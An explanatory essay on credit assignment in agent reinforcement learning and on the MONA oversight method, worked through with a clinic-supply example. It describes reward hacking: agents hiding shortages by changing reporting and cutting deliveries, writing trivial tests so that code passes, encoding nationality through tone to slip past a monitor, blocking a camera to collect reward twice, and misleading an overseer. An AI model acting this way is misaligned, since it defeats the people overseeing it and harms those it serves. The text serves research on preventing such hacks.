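The difficulty is that this takes many runs. Suppose the clinics' agent places 26 weekly orders, and each one either prevents a clinic-day of shortage or causes one, with equal probability. To judge the week-4 order, a trainer takes the net clinic-days of shortage prevented in the whole run and reverses the sign if the agent chose the harmful option in week 4. This estimate is correct on average, at 1. But the other 25 orders add noise with a standard deviation of √25 = 5, so the trainer needs 100 runs to reduce the standard error to 0.5. With 101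 orders, the standard deviation rises to 10, and the trainer needs 400 runs to reach the same standard error.

Real noise may not grow at exactly this rate because, as Zhang points out, it also depends on the baseline and on how an agent's actions relate to one another. He cites an experiment called RAGEN, in which agents trained on whole-run rewards settled into repetitive, safe behaviour. He treats this as evidence of one way training can fail, not as a general law.

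### Buying less noise by ignoring late effects

If rewards arrive during the run, a trainer can reduce the noise by counting later ones for less. Huo, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Environmental Feedback*, write the discounted return from step *t* as

*R*ₜ = *r*ₜ + *γr*ₜ₊₁ + *γ*²*r*ₜ₊₂ + … ,

where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and *γ* is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

Suppose the concentrated order in week 4 immediately saves money worth 2 points but causes a shortage in week 15 that subtracts 5 points. Each week from 4 to 26 also adds unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 1.

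| Discount factor per week | Weight on week 15 | Average credit for the order | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | −3.0 | 4.8 |
| 0.95 | 57% | −0.8 | 3.0 |
| 0.9 | 31% | +0.4 | 2.3 |
| 0.8 | 9% | +1.6 | 1.7 |

A factor of 0.9 cuts the noise by more than half, but it also trains the agent to treat a harmful order as a good one. More runs would reduce the noise further but would not correct this error.

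Training software usually discounts outcomes by the number of steps rather than the number of weeks. If the agent takes 500 steps between the order and the shortage, a discount factor of 0.99 reduces the weight of the shortage to about 0.7 per cent. Splitting the same work into smaller steps would reduce that weight further, although the shortage would be just as bad.

### Comparing runs of the same task

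A popular way to set the baseline is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The agent attempts the same task several times, and every step of run *i* gets the credit

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − *μ*) ÷ *σ*,

where *R*ᵢ is the run's reward, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

Suppose two of eight runs succeed and score 1, while the other six score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.43. Each step's credit is its run's score minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. Every step of a successful run therefore gets about +1.73, and every step of a failed run gets about −0.58, whether or not the step was useful.

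Part of this penalty on useful steps cancels out across runs, though papers on credit assignment often begin with a fair objection to it. If the clinics' agent checks the rival supplier's stock in both successful runs and in three of the failed ones, the five checks receive (2 × 1.73) − (3 × 0.58) ≈ +1.73 in total, so training encourages checking. If the agent checks in all eight runs, the total is zero.

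A group with no successes is worse, because every run gets zero credit and the agent learns nothing from them. This is common early in training. In *TRCA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026; a different Zhang from the survey's author) sampled runs from a 1.5-billion-parameter model on several long tasks. The model failed in 96.5 per cent of the runs, and 85.6 per cent of the groups contained no success.

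### Crediting changes in a prediction

Instead of waiting for the noise to average out, a trainer can estimate how well a run is going at each step. A value estimate, *V*(*s*), predicts the final result from situation *s*. The credit for a step is then the change in the prediction plus any reward received on the way:

*δ*ₜ = *r*ₜ + *γV*(*s*ₜ₊₁) − *V*(*s*ₜ).

A second model, called a critic, usually learns *V* during training. The table shows invented predictions for the clinics. Success means getting through the 26 weeks without a shortage.

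| Event | Predicted chance of success afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Start of week 4 | 60% | |
| Agent concentrates its orders, week 4 | 55% | −5 points |
| Supplier raises its price, week 10 | 40% | −15 points |
| Outbreak, week 13 | 15% | −25 points |
| Van breaks down and three clinics run out, week 15 | 0% | −15 points |

Whatever the agent did just before the outbreak gets five times as much blame as the order in week 4. If the predictions are accurate, the extra blame reflects only bad luck, and the same action will gain credit in runs without an outbreak. But if the critic hasn't yet learned that concentrated orders lead to price rises, the week-4 order will get too little blame in every run. Value estimates usually fail this way, by assigning blame to actions taken just before the bad news arrived instead of the earlier action that started the trouble.

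Critics are also hard to train. Tan and colleagues quote results for ALFWorld, a test in which agents carry out household tasks in a text-based world. With a 7-billion-parameter model, a method with a critic succeeded on 80.4 per cent of tasks and GRPO on 77.6 per cent. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method with a critic did much worse than GRPO, succeeding on 54.4 per cent of tasks compared with 72.8 per cent. Some training methods help the critic by giving it information the agent doesn't have. SWEET-RL, which Zhang describes, gives the critic the correct answer and the rest of the run.

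RUDDER (Arjona-Medina et al., 2019) is an earlier attempt to assign credit to the steps that caused a result. It trains a model on complete runs to predict the final return from the steps so far, then credits each step with the change in that prediction. Training therefore doesn't have to pass a late result back through a long series of value estimates. The method assumes that whatever changes the prediction also changes the result. If the clinics' agent makes emergency phone calls mainly in runs that are already going wrong, the prediction may drop when it makes a call. Training would then discourage the calls even if they help.

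Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, found a way to do without a trained critic when the task has a known answer. They train agents to answer hard questions by searching documents. After each use of a tool, a frozen copy of the original model reads the transcript, and the software calculates how probable that model finds the correct answer. The remaining gap, *d*, is the average negative log-probability of each token in the answer, plus a small constant. The basic credit for a tool call is

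ln(*d* before the call ÷ *d* after it).

A search that reduces the gap from 4 to 2 receives a credit of ln 2 ≈ +0.69. A redundant search that then leaves the gap at 2 receives none, and a misleading page that raises it to 3 receives −0.41. The total, ln(4 ÷ 3) ≈ +0.29, depends only on the first and last gaps, so the agent can't gain credit by adding pointless searches.

A search may turn up a link that is useful only once a later call opens it. TRACE therefore credits each call with a weighted average of the changes from that call and the next two, with weights in the ratio 1 : 0.8 : 0.64. It then adds a smaller share of this credit to the GRPO credit for the whole run. In tests with a 4-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 30.0 per cent with no step credit, 34.7 and 35.6 per cent with moderate windows of calls, and 28.9 per cent with the longest window. Each figure comes from a single training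 run, but the pattern fits the trade-off in discounting, where a longer window catches more late effects and also more noise.

TRACE assumes that progress makes the correct answer more predictable, so it may undervalue a search that only rules out a false lead. Tao and colleagues also doubt that TRACE would suit long or open-ended outputs, such as a change to many software files. The clinics' agent has no correct answer to predict.

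### Looking back from the result

After a run ends, a trainer can check which of its actions are more common in successful runs than in runs overall. Suppose the agent splits its order in 40 per cent of all runs from a given situation, but in 60 per cent of the runs that end well. By Bayes' rule, success is 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5 times as likely after a split order as on average. Hindsight methods multiply the action's credit by this ratio.

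An agent can write too many different sentences to repeat each one often enough for its probability to be estimated by counting. Tan and colleagues' method, HCAPO, instead shows the model a successful ending and measures how probable the model then finds each action in the run. In theory, this probability should be compared with the same action's probability when the result is unknown. That ratio is too hard to calculate, so HCAPO divides each action's score by the average score for the run's actions, which compares different actions when the result is known. An action that the model would have found probable anyway, such as opening the next page, could therefore score well without contributing much.

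HCAPO also multiplies the score by the final reward. If a failed run earns zero reward, the product is zero for every step in it, so the method can't pick out the useful steps.

Zhang adds that knowing the result isn't enough to tell luck from contribution. He distinguishes between an agent that had enough information and chose badly, one that lacked the information, and one that sensibly took a step to find out more. Most current methods don't make this distinction. In week 4, the clinics' agent couldn't have known about the outbreak in week 13, and training it to act as if it had known would not help next year.

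*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin et al., 2026) has the agent identify the important turns. When its history grows too long to read, the agent replaces it with a summary that cites those turns. Training then compares the citations across several runs on the same question. A type of turn cited in at least two successful runs and no failed ones gets the most credit. One cited in at least two failed runs and no successful ones can get an extra penalty, and one cited in both gets no adjustment.

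The comparison across runs is necessary because an agent could otherwise cite every turn to collect the bonus. When Yin and colleagues removed the penalty for repeated failures, their 8-billion-parameter model searched excessively and did not settle on an answer, and its accuracy fell from 40.6 to 26.5 per cent. The method also assumes that turns contribute independently, which would be doubtful in the clinics' case because their order and the supplier's later price rise did harm together.

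### Scoring steps when no run succeeds

A trainer can also score steps by what they visibly achieve. TRCA does this with checklists, one for each type of task, that a language model writes before training. The items cover useful evidence that a step reveals, required operations that it completes, and invalid actions. One part of the reward counts every item a step satisfies. The other part, which has four times the weight, counts an item only the first time a run satisfies it, so the agent gains less by repeating itself.

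These rewards are added to the final result, so they can still separate good steps from bad ones when all eight runs fail. Zhang and colleagues used human annotations and an AI judge to find that 72.2 per cent of the actions in failed runs carried some useful signal, such as valid execution or progress on the task.

Huo and colleagues' method, EFCA, scores each step using the environment's replies. In ALFWorld, "Nothing happens" counts as −1, and a reply confirming that the agent has picked something up counts as +1. EFCA adds a further penalty when several recent steps have made no progress. It then converts these signals into a weight, such as 1.4 for a helpful step, and multiplies the step's discounted return by that weight.

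Multiplying works less well than adding when a run's return is zero or negative. A failed run's return of zero stays at zero whatever the weight. If the return is negative, a higher weight makes a helpful step look worse. For example, a run with 140 clinic-days of shortage might have a return of −140, and a weight of 1.4 would lower the helpful step's return to −196. The clinics would have to change the formula or use a positive score.

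Both methods assume that local progress leads to a good final result, so they have the weakness of any measure of performance. After the clinics' order in week 4, every immediate sign is good. A checklist could reward keeping a second supplier in business, but only if its author had foreseen the problem. (An overseer could instead reward each step for its expected long-run effect, which depends on the overseer's foresight.)

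### Choosing how finely to divide the credit

Credit for single steps is more specific than credit for whole runs, but it often rests on fewer comparisons. A method called GiGPO compares steps from different runs in which the agent saw the same thing, and adds the result to the whole-run credit in a fixed proportion. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes GACA, which changes the proportion from step to step:

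*A* = (1 − *λ*) × whole-run credit + *λ* × step credit.

The weight *λ* on step credit depends on how surprising a response is, meaning how low a probability the model assigned to it, compared with the model's other responses in the run. It is 0.75 for a response of average surprise and 1 for one that is at least twice as surprising. Suppose a step in a failed run has whole-run credit of −0.58 and step credit of +1. If the response is of average surprise, the combined credit is about +0.61, so training encourages the step even though the run failed.

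In ALFWorld, a 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded on 96.9 per cent of tasks with this mixture. It reached 93.1 per cent with the best fixed proportion, and 88.5 per cent when the experimenters shuffled the surprise scores among the steps of each run. The shuffled test is useful because it changes only which steps receive which weights. But each evaluation used 128 tasks, so the lead over the best fixed proportion is about five tasks. The experimenters used three random seeds to repeat the evaluation, not the training, and they reported the checkpoint that scored highest in validation.

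GACA assumes that surprising responses mark the decisions where finer credit is most useful. In 32 pairs of situations, fresh responses led to different actions 17.9 per cent of the time where the original response had been more surprising, and 10.4 per cent of the time where it had been less surprising. This shows that the agent's actions varied more in the first group, but it doesn't show that the choice mattered more there. An agent can also be confident in a wrong decision. If the clinics' agent confidently concentrated its orders, GACA would give more weight to the whole-run credit at the step where finer credit was needed.

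### Credit among several agents

When several agents work together, they share one result. A difference reward compares it with the result the team would have had if one agent had taken a default action:

*D*ᵢ = *G*(all actions) − *G*(all actions, with agent *i*'s replaced by a default),

where *G* is the team's result. Suppose one agent forecasts the clinics' demand, another buys medicines and a third schedules the vans. Together they achieve 7,100 clinic-days without a shortage.

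| Agent | Default action | Team's result with the default | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | Repeat last month's demand | 7,060 | +40 |
| Buyer | Split the order evenly | 7,130 | −30 |
| Scheduler | Use the normal route | 7,100 | 0 |

The last term in the formula doesn't depend on what agent *i* did. The agent can therefore raise its reward only by raising the team's result, and much of the noise from the other agents cancels out. If the agent were instead rewarded with the full 7,100, it would get credit for every agent's work.

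Difference rewards don't have to add up to the team's result. If the buyer and the scheduler each arrange an emergency delivery, and either delivery would have prevented 30 clinic-days of shortage, both agents get zero credit. Training might then make both less likely to arrange emergency deliveries. If preventing the shortage had required both agents, each would get credit for all 30 clinic-days. Shapley values, which average an agent's contribution over all the orders in which the team could form, remove the double counting but take much more computation.

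The trainer also has to predict how others would have reacted to the default action. If the trainer recalculates the result using everyone else's recorded actions, the comparison leaves out indirect effects, such as a supplier changing its price because of what the agent did. Rerunning the task includes these effects, but only if the trainer can rerun the suppliers' reactions too. Zhang describes C3, a method that replaces one turn with a default and usually has a language model estimate what would have followed. The credit then depends on the language model's judgement as well as the choice of default.

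### How strong the evidence is

The next table compares each method with training on whole-run credit alone. WebShop is a simulated online shop, and BrowseComp-Plus is a benchmark of questions that require many searches through a fixed set of documents. The figures are percentages of tasks completed or questions answered correctly.

| Method | Test | Model size (billions of parameters) | Whole-run credit | With the method |
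|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO | ALFWorld | 7 | 77.6 | 91.4 |
| HCAPO | WebShop | 7 | 66.1 | 73.8 |
| TRCA | ALFWorld | 7 | 83.3 | 94.5 |
| TRCA | WebShop | 7 | 75.0 | 83.8 |
| EFCA | ALFWorld | 7 | 83.3 | 96.0 |
| EFCA | WebShop | 7 | 75.0 | 78.9 |
| GACA | ALFWorld | 1.5 | 85.9 | 96.9 |
| TRACE | BrowseComp-Plus | 4 | 30.0 | 35.6 |
| TRACE | BrowseComp-Plus | 30 | 36.4 | 42.6 |
| Self-Credit | BrowseComp-Plus | 8 | 27.7 | 40.6 |
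| Self-Credit | BrowseComp-Plus | 32 | 33.3 | 47.0 |

Every method beat whole-run credit, on different kinds of task, which is good evidence that finer credit helps. The table can't be used to rank the methods, because GRPO's own score varies between papers. With the 7-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld, GRPO scores 77.6 per cent in the papers on HCAPO and GACA but 83.3 per cent in those on TRCA and EFCA. That 5.7-point gap is larger than the 4.6-point gap between the best and worst of the three methods listed for ALFWorld at that size. In BrowseComp-Plus, GRPO did better with TRACE's 4-billion-parameter model than with Self-Credit's 8-billion-parameter one, because the two teams used different training data and test procedures.

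Borrowed baselines also make some comparisons unreliable. Tan and colleagues took theirs from earlier papers, including a score of 90.8 per cent for GiGPO in ALFWorld. This gives HCAPO a lead of only 0.6 points over GiGPO, well within the variation between random seeds. Huo and colleagues quote 94.3 per cent for GiGPO with the same model size. They also report identical scores, to two decimal places, for another rival, HGPO, with the small and the large model. This is almost certainly a copying error, so EFCA's four-point lead over HGPO with the larger model is unreliable.

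Whole-run credit also produces most of the improvement in some experiments. Before training, TRACE's 4-billion-parameter model answered 7.2 per cent of the questions. GRPO raised this by 22.8 points and TRACE added another 5.6, so about four-fifths of the improvement came from GRPO's whole-run credit. Self-Credit's advantage over GRPO is larger, but part of it comes from summarising long histories. Self-Credit beat the best rival by 8.5 points with the smaller model and 5.6 with the larger, or about seven and five questions in a test of 83.

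Most of the runs were short, and even the longer ones were far shorter than those of an agent that works for months. Zhang puts typical ALFWorld and WebShop runs at 5 to 20 turns and typical web-navigation runs at 10 to 30. The WebShop agents that Tan and colleagues trained took about six to eight steps. Some newer experiments used longer runs. Self-Credit's agents averaged 38 or 39 turns in BrowseComp-Plus, and Tao and colleagues allowed up to 60 tool calls in training.

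The length of the runs may matter less than the kinds of consequences these tests leave out. The effects of an action arrive within minutes, and nobody changes their behaviour in response. For example, prices don't rise in a simulated kitchen, and a fixed collection of documents stays the same no matter who searches it. We can therefore learn little from the results about the clinics' order in week 4, which did its harm through other people's decisions.

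### Contribution or prediction

Zhang sorts claims about credit into four levels, according to the evidence behind them:

1. The trainer restores the earlier state and tries both actions.
2. The trainer compares recorded actions under stated assumptions, such as no hidden common cause.
3. A model estimates what would have happened otherwise.
4. A score predicts success or stands in for it.

Difference rewards belong on the top level if the trainer reruns the task from a restored state. HCAPO and the usual form of C3 belong on the third level. Critics, RUDDER, TRACE, TRCA and EFCA belong on the fourth level unless someone has checked their scores against real alternatives. GACA only combines other estimates, so its credit is no more causal than those estimates are.

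Plain whole-run credit is easier to justify as causal than most of these refinements. Its comparisons rest on choices that the agent made partly at random, so it meets the second level's conditions when the trainer has the agent's full input and the probabilities of its choices. The refinements reduce noise by adding assumptions about which steps matter. If those assumptions are wrong, more data won't correct the error, which is one reason TRACE, HCAPO, TRCA and GACA keep whole-run credit as part of the mixture.

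Predictive credit can still be good enough for training. An agent that learns to open relevant documents will answer more questions even if the algorithm gives each search slightly too much or too little credit. But training changes the agent's behaviour, so a sign that used to predict success may stop predicting it, as happens when a surrogate measure is used as the reward.

Most available checks on the credit itself are indirect. Yin and colleagues compared the turns their agent cited with the searches that found a key document. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement, their 32-billion-parameter model scored 59.7, while citing every turn would have scored 43.1. The agent's citations are therefore informative, but finding a key document only suggests progress. A more direct test would replay a random sample of steps with alternative actions and count how often the credit had the right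 sign.

### Late and disputed rewards

Even a perfect method of dividing credit needs a reward to divide. In one ALFWorld task, TRCA reached a success rate of 69.2 per cent after 3,840 runs, while GRPO had reached only 46.7 per cent after 6,400. But even 3,840 runs of the clinics' 26-week task would take about 1,920 years if done one after another, or require 153,600 clinics if done all at once.

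Trainers therefore have to use a simulator or an early surrogate for most of the learning, and its errors carry over into training. They can still use the real result when it arrives, but by then they may have updated the agent many times. They would have to reweight the old runs to fit the new agent, and over long runs the weights soon become too uneven to be useful. Any harm that appears after the trainer stops counting is also left out. If the trainer fixes the reward in week 26 and the rival supplier goes bankrupt in week 30, the reward leaves out that loss.

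A dispute about one run's result can change the credit for every run in its group. Suppose the clinics' managers count two of eight runs as successes, but the finance office says a third also succeeded because it saved so much money. If the trainer counts the third run as a success, GRPO's credit for each step of that run changes from −0.58 to +1.29. Credit in the two undisputed successes falls from +1.73 to +1.29, and the penalty in the five remaining failures grows from −0.58 to −0.77.

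Occasional random mistakes in scoring mostly average out over more runs, but consistent mistakes don't. If remote clinics rarely report their shortages, an agent can raise its score by sending them less medicine, and a better method of assigning credit will help it learn this sooner. TRCA's checklists depend less on the final score, but whoever approves them still has to weigh cost against supply.

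A trainer can see how much a dispute matters by calculating the credit under each side's scoring rule. If both rules give a step the same sign, the agent can learn from that step before the dispute is settled. In the disputed run, the two rules give every step opposite signs, so the managers and the finance office have to agree on what they want before the agent can learn anything reliable from the run.

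## Supervising actions whose results cannot be foreseen

The managers of the 40 clinics can wait to judge their agent by its results, or they can judge each step as the agent takes it. OpenAI calls feedback on a final result "outcome supervision" and feedback on each step "process supervision."

Judging an agent by its results leaves it free to find methods nobody had thought of, but it also rewards luck. Without the outbreak in week 13, the concentrated order in week 4 might have looked like good management. It can also reward a harmful strategy that nobody notices. Suppose the agent persuades remote clinics to report their stocks monthly instead of weekly, and later sends them less medicine. Many of their shortages now go unrecorded, so the agent's score improves each time it repeats this strategy.

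*Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a 2022 essay by Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant, argues for judging the steps an AI system takes. For some tasks, such as forecasting the effects of a policy over decades, the results arrive too late to be used to judge the work. People often trust work of this kind because they understand how it was done. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. The essay also warns that capable systems will eventually learn to game whatever measure of results their developers choose.

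The drawback of judging each step is that overseers can reward only what they recognise as good. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players, who later saw that it was brilliant. An overseer scoring each move would have given it a low score.

### How MONA works

Feedback on every step doesn't by itself prevent long harmful strategies. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards that follow an action, so a step can still earn credit for raising the score of a later one. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a training method that removes this credit. (The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" and has nothing to do with the café's agent.)

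The target is reward hacking, which means getting a high reward through behaviour the designer wouldn't want. A multi-step reward hack needs at least two steps, because no single step is enough. In the remote clinics example, monthly reporting hides few shortages unless the agent also cuts deliveries, and weekly reporting would reveal the cuts.

Ordinary training looks for the action *a*ₜ in situation *s*ₜ that maximises

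*r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) + E[*γr*(*s*ₜ₊₁, *a*ₜ₊₁) + *γ*²*r*(*s*ₜ₊₂, *a*ₜ₊₂) + …].

MONA replaces everything inside the square brackets with an overseer's judgement, and maximises

*r*ᴵ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) + *r*ᴬ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ).

Here *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward for the step, and *r*ᴬ is the non-myopic approval, which is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves later prospects. The overseer must make this estimate without using what happened afterwards.

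The table applies both formulas to the clinics, with invented points and no discounting. The ordinary credit leaves out approval.

| Action | Immediate reward | Approval | Later effect on the recorded score | Ordinary credit | MONA credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrate the orders; overseer expects a price rise | +2 | −4 | −5 | −3 | −2 |
| Concentrate the orders; overseer expects no reaction | +2 | 0 | −5 | −3 | +2 |
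| Ask remote clinics to report monthly | 0 | 0 | +6 | +6 | 0 |

In the last row, ordinary training reinforces the change in reporting because the change later hides shortages. MONA doesn't, even though the overseer suspects nothing. But the middle row shows the drawback of this protection. The overseer failed to foresee the supplier's reaction, and MONA doesn't train on the real shortage, which would have corrected the mistake.

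Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this. By their definition, an agent has an incentive to control something if it could get more reward by controlling it directly. Ordinary training gives the agent an incentive, with each action, to control every later situation and reward. MONA limits this incentive to the situation the action directly produces, the action's immediate reward and the approval it receives. In a blog post also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah compare the strategies people can evaluate to the area lit by a spotlight. Other research tries to widen the lit area, whereas MONA removes the training incentive to leave it.

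The agent can still gain by impressing the overseer, because approval is part of its reward. For example, the clinics' agent could falsely claim that a supplier has promised to hold its price. MONA does not prevent this single-step gaming. Farquhar and colleagues argue that it is easier to deal with, because a single action offers fewer ways to mislead and the overseer can choose steps small enough to limit the damage. That is plausible for one order of medicine, where the overseer can call the supplier, but less plausible when the step is writing a 200-page contract.

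MONA also doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid multi-step hacks. Each step of a harmful plan might happen to look best to the overseer. If monthly reporting saves the clinics paperwork, an overseer may approve it for that reason, which makes it possible to hide shortages even though nobody planned this. An agent may also have picked up long-term goals from other parts of its training.

### Three test environments

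Farquhar and colleagues built three environments in which ordinary training would produce a multi-step hack, then compared ordinary training with MONA in them. Both methods used the same rewards, so they differed only in whether earlier steps got credit for later rewards.

In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a small programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second copy of the model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code's score was mainly the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The prompt told the agent to be a bad programmer, which left room for training to improve its performance.

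After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained agent responded to a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times. The test used a list that was already in order, so code that returned the list unchanged passed. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. Across ten training runs, ordinary training produced higher scores on the agent's own tests, while MONA produced higher scores on separate, high-quality tests that were not used to compute the reward.

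In the second environment, the agent summarised an invented loan application, then accepted or rejected it after seeing only the summary. The experimenters made the right answer match the applicant's nationality every time but match their cash flow only 70 per cent of the time. They wanted the agent to ignore nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it in the summary. A right decision scored +1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent relying on cash flow could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

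The MONA agent scored about 0.4. The ordinarily trained agent scored nearly 1, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. When the experimenters changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinarily trained agent's score fell sharply, so it was using nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

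The monitor may not have taught the agent to hide its reasoning. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the agent still used tone. They suspect that earlier safety training had made the model reluctant to mention nationality. At first, the summaries also misled a frozen model that had never learned the code, so the hack was not yet fully multi-step. Coordination between the agent's two steps developed later in training.

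The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the run when it detects a box going in. An agent that first blocks the camera with one box can push both in and collect the reward twice. Runs could last 50 steps, far longer than in the other two environments. In the version with a neural network, ordinary training led to the camera trick in 91.5 per cent of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7 per cent. With MONA, the figures were 0 and 99.9 per cent. MONA also removed the trick from an agent that always used it at the start of training, so it does more than keep agents from discovering hacks.

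An experiment in another environment, a series of auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach two bidders to take turns winning at very low prices. The bidders tried this but went back to bidding up to their limits, as they also did under MONA. Ordinary training therefore produced no hack for MONA to prevent.

These are good demonstrations of the mechanism, but weaker evidence of how often ordinary training would produce such hacks elsewhere, because the researchers designed the environments to make hacks likely and easy to see. None of the environments includes people who change their behaviour in response to the agent, as the clinics' suppliers do.

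### The cost in performance

An agent trained with MONA will nearly always earn less of the measured reward than one trained the ordinary way, because MONA doesn't maximise the total. Whether the agent is worse depends on how well the measure reflects what people want. In the programming environment, the MONA agent scored lower on the measure but was the better programmer. In Go, where the rules define winning exactly, AlphaGo probably wouldn't have played its famous move if it had been trained with MONA.

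An agent trained with MONA can still outperform its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the reward an expert would earn from the next situation onward, a perfectly trained MONA agent earns at least as much as the expert. But the theorem assumes that somebody can calculate the expert's future reward, and it measures success by the same reward, which might be wrong.

Developers can recover some of the lost performance by training each action on rewards from the next few steps as well as its own. In Camera Dropbox, longer horizons generally improved performance but made the camera trick more likely. Ought's essay anticipated commercial pressure to go further, because a system made of separately judged parts can almost always score better on a given measure if its developers train the whole system on that measure.

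In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of that time, where developers could usually notice and fix hacks. They thought it might become necessary, though not sufficient, once developers could no longer count on detecting or fixing important hacks.

### Approval from a trained model

People can't approve millions of training steps by hand, so a practical version of MONA would need a model to give much of the approval. Heath (2026) tested this in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. He first confirmed the original contrast, but his neural-network results came from files that Farquhar and colleagues had released, so the 91.5 per cent is not an independent replication. He then trained two simple classifiers to predict whether a step belonged to intended behaviour or to the camera trick, and used the difference between their predictions as approval.

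The best agent trained this way never used the camera trick, but it did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time, and an agent that mostly fails has few chances to cheat. Heath gave this agent 1,536 training steps, compared with roughly a million in the original experiments, and ran most settings only once. With more training it might have learned the task, the trick or both. The result shows that approval from a model can be too weak to teach an agent much, but it is little evidence that such approval is safe.

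Preventing hacking also depends on how the approval is made. Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model finish each loan decision and used the actual result as the approval. Hacking returned, because the agent learned to influence the frozen model through the tone of its summaries. At the extreme, an overseer who plays every action out in the real world and rewards the result has recreated ordinary training.

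Better forecasters can cause the same problem. If the managers ask a prediction market how many shortages the clinics will record, traders may notice that monthly reporting hides shortages and correctly predict a low number. The overseer would then approve the hack without understanding it. The managers should instead ask how many patients will go without medicine and require the forecaster to explain the answer.

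### Whether approval needs too much foresight

MONA moves the need for foresight from the agent to the overseer. An overseer who scores the week-4 order has to predict how two suppliers will respond, and the critics of effects-based operations denied that anyone can reliably make such predictions about people. The 99.9 per cent success rate in Camera Dropbox doesn't show that an overseer can, because the experimenters calculated the approval from a perfect solution to the puzzle.

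In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (2023), Steven Byrnes argues that the overseer also lacks the agent's knowledge of the project. In his example, an AI designing an aeroplane proposes asking a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. This may be an excellent idea, but the overseer would have to know the design almost as well as the AI does to tell it apart from a thousand similar proposals. The problem is worse for steps meant to gather information, such as buying a $225 safety standard to settle an uncertainty, because the overseer can't see whether the AI is really uncertain. Byrnes concludes that a system supervised this way might be unable to do anything significant. He adds that his argument assumes a particular design for future AI and may not apply to language models.

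The best reply is that an overseer only has to rank the available actions, which takes less foresight than predicting their results. In the earlier example, concentrating the orders led to 140 clinic-days of shortage on average, and splitting them evenly led to 110. Suppose an overseer estimates both figures with independent errors that follow a bell curve.

| Typical error in each estimate (standard deviation) | Chance of preferring the better order |
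|---|---|
| 10 clinic-days | 98% |
| 30 clinic-days | 76% |
| 60 clinic-days | 64% |

Even very rough forecasts are right more often than not, and their random errors largely cancel over many training steps, but a consistent error does not. If the overseer always underestimates the harm from concentrated orders by 40 clinic-days, and their random errors are typically 30 clinic-days, they will prefer the worse order about 59 per cent of the time, and training would push the agent towards it.

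The experiments give this reply some support. The approval for the programming agent did not account for how well the agent's tests covered the problem, and the approval for the loan agent checked only for mentions of nationality, yet MONA worked in both cases. When the researchers added a lot of random noise to the approval in Camera Dropbox, they could still find a horizon at which the agent performed well without hacking. But random noise is easier to tolerate than consistent error, and the critics of effects-based operations worried about planners who consistently underestimate how an opponent will react.

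An overseer can also revise a judgement as the work goes on. In the discussion under the blog post, Shah gives the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. If the overseer carelessly approves a click on the menu, they can approve going back at the next step. The agent is slower but still useful. Revising the judgement later works poorly for the week-4 order, because by the time the price rises in week 10, the rival supplier has already cut its stock.

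An overseer who revises forecasts must also avoid turning results back into a reward. If the overseer notices that recorded shortages fell after the clinics switched to monthly reporting, and begins to approve such switches, those approvals will still reinforce the hack, only more slowly. Revising a forecast for a reason that the overseer can state and check is safer. After the price rise, for example, the overseer could compare the supplier's prices for large and small customers and rate concentrated orders lower from then on.

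### Orders by intent

Approving every step an agent takes is a form of central control. Mattis wanted to replace such control with mission-type orders, which state the purpose and leave the method open. Pfaff quotes the US Army's current definition of mission command, which calls for "decentralized execution appropriate to the situation".

Central control would take up much of the clinic managers' time. Their agent placed 1,000 orders in the first 13 weeks. At ten minutes each, approving them all would have taken about 13 hours a week, and twice that in the second half, when the agent doubled its orders. A tired manager approving the 80th order for gloves also adds very little safety. Approving only the 300 orders for critical medicines would have taken under four hours a week in the first 13 weeks.

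An order by intent might tell the agent to keep two weeks' stock of an antibiotic at every clinic so that no patient misses treatment. If a flood closes one clinic and its patients go to another, an agent that understands the purpose will send the stock to the second clinic. A rule that lists permitted deliveries would allow this only if its author had anticipated the flood.

Delegation of this kind works when the subordinate shares the commander's purpose and reports honestly. An army has reason to expect both from an officer, who has years of training, a career to protect and comrades who will suffer if a report is false. Byrnes points out that even a lazy employee cares somewhat about next week's meeting with the boss. MONA gives an agent no incentive to care whether anyone reads an email it has just sent. An agent trained on results has an incentive to care about its score, which may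 differ from its managers' purpose. Managers therefore cannot assume that either kind of agent shares their purpose and reports honestly.

The managers can test whether the agent shares their purpose by using situations like the flood, in which following an order literally would defeat its aim. These situations should look like ordinary work and differ from those used in training. To test for honesty, the managers can compare the agent's reports with stock counts and suppliers' invoices, especially after failures that the agent might want to hide. If about 60 such checks find no false reports, the managers can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of false reports in similar situations is below 5 per cent. That may be enough to let the agent order gloves unsupervised, but not to let it sign contracts.

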